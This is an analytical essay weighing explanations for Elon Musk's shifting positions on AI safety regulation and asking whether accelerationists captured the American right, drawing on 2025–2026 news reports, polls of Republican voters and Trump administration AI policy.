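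Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the race to a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race each other. If one races, the other loses ground by slowing down and barely reduces the danger. If one slows down, the other can win by racing. Each lab therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. Someone who sees AI this way should support limits that bind every lab but refuse to slow down alone. Experts similarly told Fortune (2026) that no single company can credibly slow down without ceding ground to less cautious rivals.

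Part of Musk's conduct fits this dilemma. xAI has never slowed down by itself, and he backed both the pause letter and SB 1047. But if only a common rule can stop the race, Musk had a strong reason to use his access to the president to push for one, and there is no sign that he did. He could answer that even a common rule is hopeless, which would explain his silence in office but not his support for SB 1047. The dilemma also doesn't explain why xAI hasn't admitted outside evaluators.

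### Rivalry

During the OpenAI trial, William Savitt implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios. If Savitt is right, Musk can be expected to support limits while xAI is behind and lose interest when it catches up.

One possible explanation is that Musk warns about AI when his own companies are behind. The pause letter fits this, since xAI had no model to pause. So does his September 2026 statement that "Dario is right". A month earlier, he had told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

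Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 is hard to explain by self-interest, because the bill would have burdened xAI too. He may have thought it would hurt OpenAI more, or expected a veto that would spare xAI from having to comply. There is no evidence for either, and he endorsed the bill before the Assembly had voted on it.

The timing of Musk's support for limits also fits poorly with the rivalry explanation. xAI has trailed the leading labs for most of its existence, so rivalry should have led him to support limits fairly steadily. But he said nothing about SB 53 in 2025, although it would have applied to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as xAI.

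Rivalry also fits poorly with Musk's sales of computing power to competitors, though the sales are lucrative. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it ordered arrives in December, and that Google pays roughly $800 million a month. Together, those payments would come to about $47 billion a year. Musk doesn't seem proud of the sales, since he reportedly renamed his engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (*Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, International Business Times UK, 2026). The sales also give him a financial reason to dislike a slowdown, because a customer that trains fewer models may eventually rent fewer chips.

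Some people suspect that the whole AI industry talks about safety to suppress competition. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI want the government to ban cheaper open-source models in the name of safety. That suspicion fits Musk badly. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in the same week he proposed that leading American and Chinese companies evaluate each other's models before release. A company hoping to shut out Chinese competitors would be unlikely to invite them to inspect its products.

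### Priorities

When Trump returned to office, Transformer wrote that other priorities had probably captured Musk's attention. Olson was less charitable in *Musk's abrupt silence on AI concerns is deafening*, attributing the silence to political capital and business interests. She compared it with his record on climate change, which he founded Tesla to fight before siding with politicians who oppose electric cars.

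Musk was silent about AI safety policy during his time at DOGE, as both versions predict. His campaign donations are consistent with both versions, since he gave hundreds of millions of dollars to candidates with no common position on AI. He also told Patel, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about."

That ranking is hard to reconcile with his own numbers. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and no saving in the federal budget compares with that. Transformer therefore called his inaction a "stunning abdication of responsibility". Musk could defend the ranking by saying that he had no way to lower the risk, but that defense would rest mostly on inevitability.

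Musk's workload in government does not explain his silence on AI safety laws, which continued after he left DOGE. He was also paying attention to AI while in government, when he attacked Stargate and fought over the Emirati data center. Both disputes were about who would own the computing power, so rivalry is the more likely motive for them.

Olson's version at least explains why Musk might have avoided annoying Trump. He had less to fear from Republican voters. In AI Policy Institute polling that Transformer cited, 76% of them preferred Musk's views on AI to Marc Andreessen's.

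Musk's retreat in September 2026 may also have been political. On September 13, the day after Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for spreading fears about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. By September 16, Musk had clarified that he agreed with Amodei about how serious the danger was, but not with his whole plan to slow and regulate AI, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). It is unclear whether he clarified this before or after Trump's remarks. Either way, the clarification makes xAI's unchanged pace that autumn look less like a broken promise, because Musk had promised less than the headlines suggested.

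### Distrust of government reviewers

Musk says he prefers review by rival labs because officials don't understand the technology well enough. He also told Patel that government may be "the biggest danger of AI and robotics going wrong" because it has a monopoly on violence. Mowshowitz points out that this is hard to reconcile with Musk's belief that AI will end up in charge, since a government that has lost control to AI would no longer be the main danger.

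Someone with this distrust should prefer peer review to a regulator, and Musk has been asking for peer review since July 2026. At a technology conference in Los Angeles that September, he said companies should stop evaluating themselves and could start testing each other's models without waiting for a new regulator, 凤凰网 reported.

His earlier positions are harder to explain. His support for SB 1047 is less inconsistent than it looks, because the bill would have left testing to developers and would not have required an official to approve a model before release. But in 2023 he wanted a federal "referee". Perhaps he lost faith in officials while at DOGE, although he has not said that his time there changed his mind about AI.

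Musk also backed a role for government the same month he proposed peer review. On 14 July 2026, Hassabis called for a standards body to test frontier models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that the AI industry would pay for the body, the federal government would oversee it, and its voluntary reviews could eventually become binding. Musk publicly endorsed the idea, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. The article compares the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Within days, Musk told The Economist that the government should step in only as a last resort.

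These positions are compatible if Musk objects more to ignorant reviewers than to government itself, since an industry-funded body could hire people who understand the models. He also seems unlikely to distrust the state in general, because his company lets the Pentagon use Grok for any lawful purpose.

### Changed belief

Musk's risk estimates have barely changed, which is evidence against the explanation that he stopped believing in the danger. In September 2026, according to Legum, he more or less agreed with a figure of about 10%, the bottom of his earlier range of 10–20%. He may have become slightly more hopeful, but he also said that week that the danger was "very significant at this point".

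A few days earlier, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Musk had been much more dismissive, calling it a "psy op" and saying it seemed "like a setup". Within days he accepted the warning and took credit for having raised the alarm himself, which suggests that his first reaction came from distrust of Coxon.

Mowshowitz thinks Musk's values have changed, so that he still expects the same odds but would mind the bad outcome less, as long as conscious and intelligent AI survived. This fits Musk's resigned tone at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025. But by then he had already founded xAI and kept quiet through his months in government, so a change of values explains those decisions only if it came well before he mentioned it. His commitment to building superintelligence could also have caused the change, because it gave him good reason to make peace with what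 superintelligence might do.

### Which explanations survive

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Limits for everyone, no restraint alone | Pause letter, SB 1047, xAI's pace | Unused access to Trump; no outside evaluators |
| Rivalry | Support for limits while xAI is behind | Pause letter, Emirati dispute | SB 1047, silence on SB 53, chip rentals |
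| Priorities | Silence during DOGE | Silence in office, campaign money | Stargate and Emirati disputes |
| Distrust of reviewers | Peer review instead of a regulator | Proposals of July and September 2026 | The 2023 "referee", Hassabis's standards body |
| Changed belief | Falling risk estimates | Resigned tone since 2025 | Estimate still about 10% |

The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that Musk no longer believes in the danger. His distrust of reviewers may explain what kind of oversight he has wanted since 2026, but it does little to explain why he asked for none while he was in government.

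The inevitability, rivalry and priorities explanations are compatible. Musk can believe that someone will build superintelligence, want to be that person, and still care more about other fights than about rules for AI. Inevitability and rivalry together explain why he races to build AI, and why he demanded control of OpenAI in 2017, when he had no AI company of his own to protect. But they don't explain well why he didn't push for common limits when he had influence in Washington. His priorities explain that better.

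A rule that binds xAI as tightly as its competitors should appeal to Musk if he fears an AI race he considers inevitable, but not if he wants to win it. He supported SB 1047 in 2024 but did not back SB 53, a weaker law, a year later. These two cases are too little evidence to show which motive is stronger.

None of the five explanations accounts for Musk's silence in June 2025 about the proposal to stop states from regulating AI. He would be expected to oppose it if he wanted common limits, or to support it if he had come to distrust regulators. The explanation that he had other priorities comes closest, but he was already attacking the bill that contained the proposal.

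xAI's weak safety record is also puzzling. If the future depends on the values of whoever builds superintelligence first, Musk should be spending more than anyone on getting those values right. In February 2026, after reports that xAI's safety team had gone, he replied that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to reassure outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams, which Mowshowitz says is false. A former employee gave The Verge a different reason, that "safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". The source is anonymous, but the claim fits Musk's long campaign against "woke" AI, and it would explain why someone so afraid of AI neglects the ordinary work of making it safe.

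### The charge of hypocrisy

Musk has made this charge against others. According to 凤凰网, at the conference in Los Angeles he mocked people at OpenAI and Anthropic for putting the chance of human extinction at 10% and then asking investors how many shares they would like. Musk had just more or less agreed with the 10% estimate, and SpaceX had sold shares to the public three months earlier.

"Hypocrisy" covers at least three kinds of inconsistency. An insincere person doesn't believe what he says. A weak-willed person believes it and thinks he ought to act on it, but gives in to temptation, like a smoker who accepts that smoking is dangerous. Someone with a self-serving strategy believes what he says and acts on it consistently, but he keeps reaching conclusions that benefit him.

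There is better evidence that Musk's warnings are sincere than that they are insincere. It includes his 2015 gift to safety research and his statement to Cursor's employees, in a staff meeting, that AI would escape human control. A warning meant only to impress regulators or hurt competitors would have had little use in that meeting. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a post about OpenAI in which Alex Bores described what looks like insincerity. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists "to do the very opposite". The closest parallel for Musk is the report that he helped stop the May 2026 executive order, which he denies.

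Weakness of will is harder to rule out, because it happens largely in private. We would expect some sign of regret or a broken resolution. Musk admitted in court that the profit motive creates some safety risk at xAI, but he has not said he ought to run the company differently. Mowshowitz suspects Musk has settled on ideas about AI that let him justify what he is doing and "sleep at night". If so, he no longer feels the conflict that a weak-willed person feels, and his conduct looks much like a self-serving strategy.

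Musk's record best fits a strategy based on three arguments he has made: that AI is coming regardless, that its builder's values will decide the outcome, and that the builders should check each other. Each argument is defensible, and acting on any of them gives Musk more power or leaves him free to keep building AI. The main exception is his support for SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI developers.

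The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on Musk's support, such as a senator seeking allies for a bill to regulate frontier models. If he were insincere, his endorsement would bring her only publicity, and she should expect him to work against her in private. If he were weak-willed, she should get a binding commitment while he was willing, which he might even welcome. If he is following a self-serving strategy, he could be a dependable ally for as long as the bill suits him. She should then check how each clause would affect xAI and its customers, and expect to lose his support if an amendment made the bill more burdensome for xAI than for its rivals. She could also ask him to do more than post on X, such as testify for the bill or let outside evaluators into xAI before the law requires it.

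## Does Musk's role count against the claim that accelerationists captured the right?

In January 2025, as Trump returned to office, the newsletter Transformer wrote that "a deregulation-obsessed faction of the tech right has seized control", based on the people Trump had picked for his AI team. Sixteen months later, just after Trump called off his first executive order on frontier models, Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that his coalition was "hardly an accelerationist monolith". They pointed to a faction around Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that wanted the order signed, and to MAGA figures who wanted something much tougher.

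Both statements can be true. Transformer's claim is about who makes AI policy, while Frazier and Rozenshtein's is about what Trump's supporters want, and a faction can run policy for a coalition that mostly disagrees with it. Frazier and Rozenshtein also concede a good deal to the other side in the same article, calling voluntary review the "ceiling" of the administration's AI policy when they think it should be the floor.

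Other writers mean something different by capture. In June 2026, Ehrett (2026) complained in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that Big Tech was "in the driver's seat" of Trump's coalition, at the expense of social conservatives. This complaint is about companies, which may want light rules simply because rules cost money. That September, Basu (2026) attributed an "accelerationist AI doctrine" to Trump himself in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*.

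### What Musk's case can refute

The claim that accelerationists captured the right combines four claims: that accelerationists got the government's AI jobs; that policy then followed their program; that the right's donors, politicians and voters share their outlook; and that accelerationist ideas caused the result. Each could be true without the rest, and Musk's case is much more relevant to some than to others.

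Musk's role counts most against the claim about outlook, which is that the right's big donors consider the danger of AI overblown. Musk is the coalition's largest donor, and he has said for twelve years that AI may wipe out humanity. The evidence that he means it is stronger than the evidence that he doesn't, so the claim needs an exception for him.

Musk is only one exception, though. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are large donors too, and Andreessen is the best-known accelerationist in the country. Accelerationists can also benefit from a donor they haven't persuaded. Musk attached no known request about AI to his donations, so his money helped elect the same deregulating Republicans that an accelerationist's money would have.

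Musk's role in filling the government's AI jobs mildly supports the capture claim, because he left those jobs to the accelerationists, whatever he thought of their ideas. He is not known to have put forward any cautious officials, and he publicly welcomed both Sacks and Krishnan.

His case says little about whether policy followed the accelerationist program, because his work in government was cutting costs.

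What Musk's role shows about causes depends on the disputed phone calls of May 2026. If he did help talk Trump out of the executive order, then someone who is no accelerationist helped produce exactly what accelerationists wanted, and their ideas can't be the whole explanation. If Musk's denial is true, most of the credit goes to Sacks, who is an accelerationist, and that fits the capture claim better. Either way, Trump's own dislike of regulation contributed.

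Two other causes would have pushed policy in the same direction. Competition with China gives a president reason to leave AI companies alone even if he knows nothing about e/acc, and Trump cited it when he dropped the order. The other cause is business interest, since companies and investors that have put billions of dollars into AI benefit from light rules whatever they believe about superintelligence.

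### The letter from Trump's allies

Musk's opinions are weak evidence about the right as a whole. Better evidence comes from a letter that the conservative group Humans First sent Trump in mid-May 2026, signed by more than 60 of his allies, including Steve Bannon. According to Axios, the signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release.

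The signatories compared such models to nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and to aircraft, which it certifies. They also wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves" (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). Neither the draft order nor SB 1047 would have required government approval, so the signatories asked for more than Musk has asked of any government since he signed the pause letter.

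WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that around three dozen of the signatories were church leaders. Others already worked on AI policy. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes blocking state AI laws. Professional campaigners organize most open letters, so their names don't discredit this one. The letter shows that an organized faction exists on the right, but 60 signatures can't show how many voters agree with it.

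It also didn't work. Axios reported at the time that most people in the White House took the opposite view, and that even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring government approval. Within a week Trump called off an order much weaker than the one his allies wanted.

### What Republican voters tell pollsters

Several organizations have polled Republicans on AI rules, and most of those organizations want such rules. The day after Trump dropped the order, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reports that 79% favored government safety testing of AI models before release, and 87% wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security. His article doesn't give the exact questions or the sample size.

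Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which once petitioned Trump to make Musk his AI adviser, published its questions in full in *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which Time describes as a nonprofit that advocates more caution about AI, did the same in AIPI (2025). It ran that survey for Transformer, which disclosed this in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Politico's *Poll* (2026) deserves the most weight because Politico is a news organization with no obvious stake in the answer.

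| Poll | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 750 Republican voters, 8–10 May 2026, margin of error 4 points | Which is closer to your view: "We've got to let the private sector cook" (Sacks) or "We're going to make sure that things stay safe" (Bessent)? | Sacks 12%, Bessent 71% |
| ARI | The same | Should companies test voluntarily, should the law require independent testing of the most advanced systems, or should there be no testing standards? | Voluntary 17%, required 71%, none 12% |
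| ARI | The same | If national security experts found that a new system posed a serious cyber or biological threat, should the government be able to delay its release? | Yes 81%, no 8% |
| AIPI | Republicans among 1,228 people, 19–21 January 2025, margin of error 3.5 points for the whole sample | Should developers face no requirements, or mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying models before release? | None 8%, mandatory 74% |
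| Politico | People who voted for Trump in 2024, May 2026 | Should the federal government stay out and let the market decide? | Yes 13% |
| Politico | Trump voters who identify as MAGA, May 2026 | Should the country put safe AI first even if China develops faster, or speed even if that means fewer safeguards? | Safety 42%, speed 42% |

Very few Republicans want no AI rules at all, regardless of who polls them. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan and so had no reason to exaggerate this, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

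The large majorities for strict rules are weaker evidence. Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose safety, so ARI's choice between Sacks and Bessent was lopsided. ARI also introduced its question about government testing by saying that Trump was considering such a plan, and 77% supported it. Some Republicans among them were probably backing Trump rather than the plan itself. ARI asked them before he changed his mind, so they might answer differently now.

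Support for AI oversight depends on how the question is worded. In June 2026, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters of all parties about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. Politico's last question is the most useful one in the table because it gave both answers a drawback. When safety meant letting China develop AI faster, it no longer had majority support among MAGA voters.

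Politico's results are also awkward for Bannon, because the MAGA voters he claims to speak for are more open to accelerationism than Trump's other voters, 54% of whom put safety first. MAGA voters may be taking their cue from the president. Other polls found a similar difference between Republicans and Democrats. Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans had grown more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. In a Fox News survey described by Balara (2025), 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development over rapid development, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to prefer rapid development.

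AIPI has also polled voters on Musk versus Andreessen. Transformer reported in early 2025 that 62% wanted the administration to focus on Musk's AI proposals, while 11% preferred Andreessen's. Among Republicans, 76% preferred Musk's views and 81% wanted him to devote "significant time" to AI policy. Transformer doesn't give the question's wording or the sample, and the question isn't among the results AIPI published for its January survey.

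This is weaker evidence for caution than it looks. Few voters can have known Andreessen's views on AI, so the answers must have depended heavily on how AIPI described the two men's positions and on how people felt about Musk. AIPI's January survey gives some idea of how much his name mattered. In a question about mandatory safety measures that named nobody, 74% of both Republicans and Democrats were in favor. With Musk's name attached, support was 14 points higher among Republicans than among all voters, at a time when he was very popular in the party. Still, the poll suggests that Republicans would have accepted safety rules if Musk had asked for them.

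In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. They showed respondents quotations about AI without naming the speakers, so that famous names would not affect the answers. Voters split almost evenly on Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. A passage from Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies win did better, with 35% agreeing and 21% disagreeing. More voters, 44%, agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man.

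These figures cover voters of every party, but they suggest that accelerationist policy appeals to voters more than accelerationist philosophy does. That may be why Sacks talks about China and red tape and not, like Beff Jezos, about thermodynamics. Toscano and Stone also found that Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who want to limit state AI laws, but that those in the states they studied most closely were more hostile. The neutral result is more convincing because their institute campaigns against such limits and the result doesn't help its case.

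Elected Republicans are also divided. Politico reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee sank Ted Cruz's plan to suspend state AI laws, and that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, pushed unsuccessfully for an AI "bill of rights." In Utah, the White House told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, called it disappointing that an "unelected federal bureaucrat" was discouraging states from acting. Platformer mentions similar pressure on Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee. Conservatives were still arguing over AI regulation at a Dallas forum in September, and *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) treats the dispute as a sign that the technology is dividing the right.

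*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states in November 2026, 40 of which went against the industry. People vote against data centers for reasons such as electricity bills, so the results don't show that they oppose superintelligence. But the results are still a setback for accelerationists, who need data centers to build AI quickly.

### Trump's AI policy in 2026

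For his first fifteen months, Trump did roughly what we would expect if accelerationists controlled his AI policy: he rejected reviews of new models, fought state laws and refused to slow anything down. Then Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and by early May 2026 the White House was opposing the company's plan to widen access to it from about 50 companies to 120. Officials were also discussing the kind of pre-release review they had mocked under Biden. Platformer wrote of "accelerationists' declining influence".

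In June the administration went further when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Officials also managed the launch of OpenAI's newest model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier AI companies told Politico this improvised oversight did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Some industry leaders who had backed Trump to escape regulation were now asking him for formal rules. They had a commercial interest in complaining, but forcing a leading American model off the market is not part of any accelerationist program.

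The safety campaigners hadn't asked for this either. In late May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that if Trump dropped the order, the government would deal with AI companies through back channels, on terms it set case by case. The controls on Anthropic came less than three weeks later and created no standard that another company could follow. The administration had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in their dispute over military use of its models, so it is hard to tell whether the controls were driven by fear of the models or anger at the company.

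In September Trump sided with the accelerationists again. On the 10th he dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction. By the 13th Amodei, Altman and Musk had all backed a slowdown. When reporters asked Trump about it, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but said that the people asking for them were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

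The next day Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose". ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) quotes both remarks. Scribner (2026) counted this as the third time in three days that Trump had pushed back against calls for safety rules, in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.

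Trump was rejecting a proposal that his largest donor had just endorsed, which is good evidence that Musk had little influence over AI policy by then. The evidence would be stronger if Musk had pushed for the proposal, but within days he said he didn't agree with all of Amodei's plan.

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had backed the same proposal, so the rejection also counts against the theory that Trump does whatever the big AI companies want. Investors were happier with him. In October, at a week of events in San Francisco, ABC News found venture capitalists and founders "ebullient" about the White House's approach. Andreessen Horowitz, whose head advises Trump on science and technology, had helped to organize the events.

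By late September the White House was "lonely" in insisting that AI must speed ahead without ground rules from governments, according to Gold (2026) in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. She noted that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a different position from Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is." That somewhat weakens Trump's main reason for refusing rules, which was the need to beat China.

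Trump kept the decision for himself both in forcing Anthropic to withdraw its models in June and in refusing new rules in September, although the two policies look like opposites. The e/acc accelerationists object to anyone steering the technology from above, which is what Trump proposes to do when he offers himself as the guardrail. He seems to dislike rules that would bind him as well as the companies. This explains the policies of 2026 better than accelerationism does, but it is little help in predicting the next one, because a president who wants to keep his options open might do almost anything.

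### Offices, policy and a movement

Defenders of the capture claim have a good answer to the example of Musk. They can say that a faction has captured a party when even people who disagree with the faction pay for its victories and keep quiet, as Musk did. On this view, his fears about AI are irrelevant, and his silence in 2025 is a sign of capture.

That answer is fair on jobs and policy, where only conduct matters, but it fails as an account of what the right believes. It is also too convenient, because if Musk had fought for safety rules and lost, the same people could have cited his defeat as proof of capture.

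Those who reject the claim can reply that the accelerationists' power depends on Trump. Sacks had to call him to stop an order that officials had spent weeks negotiating, and Trump signed a similar one twelve days later. A faction that had taken over the party wouldn't have lost a Senate vote on state AI laws 99–1, and the White House wouldn't have needed to pressure Republican legislators in three states. But Trump is president, so his support can be enough to decide policy. The agreement reached in September was voluntary and 308 words long, even though Bannon's allies wanted mandatory tests and most Republican voters told pollsters they did too.

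Capturing the right can mean capturing its offices, its policy or its movement. Accelerationists captured the main White House AI offices in early 2025, though never the Treasury, and their hold weakened when Sacks left his post in March 2026. They have mostly gotten their way on policy since early 2025, with a serious interruption between the announcement of Mythos in April and the return of Anthropic's models in July. They have not captured the movement. Musk's role is evidence only about that, and the polls are better evidence because he may be unusual among Republicans.

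The movement could still change. MAGA voters are already evenly divided when pollsters ask them to choose between safety and speed, and Republicans have been warming to AI while Trump promotes it. If they take their view of AI from him, accelerationists can gain their support by continuing to persuade Trump, without having to persuade millions of people who distrust technology companies. That support may not outlast his presidency.
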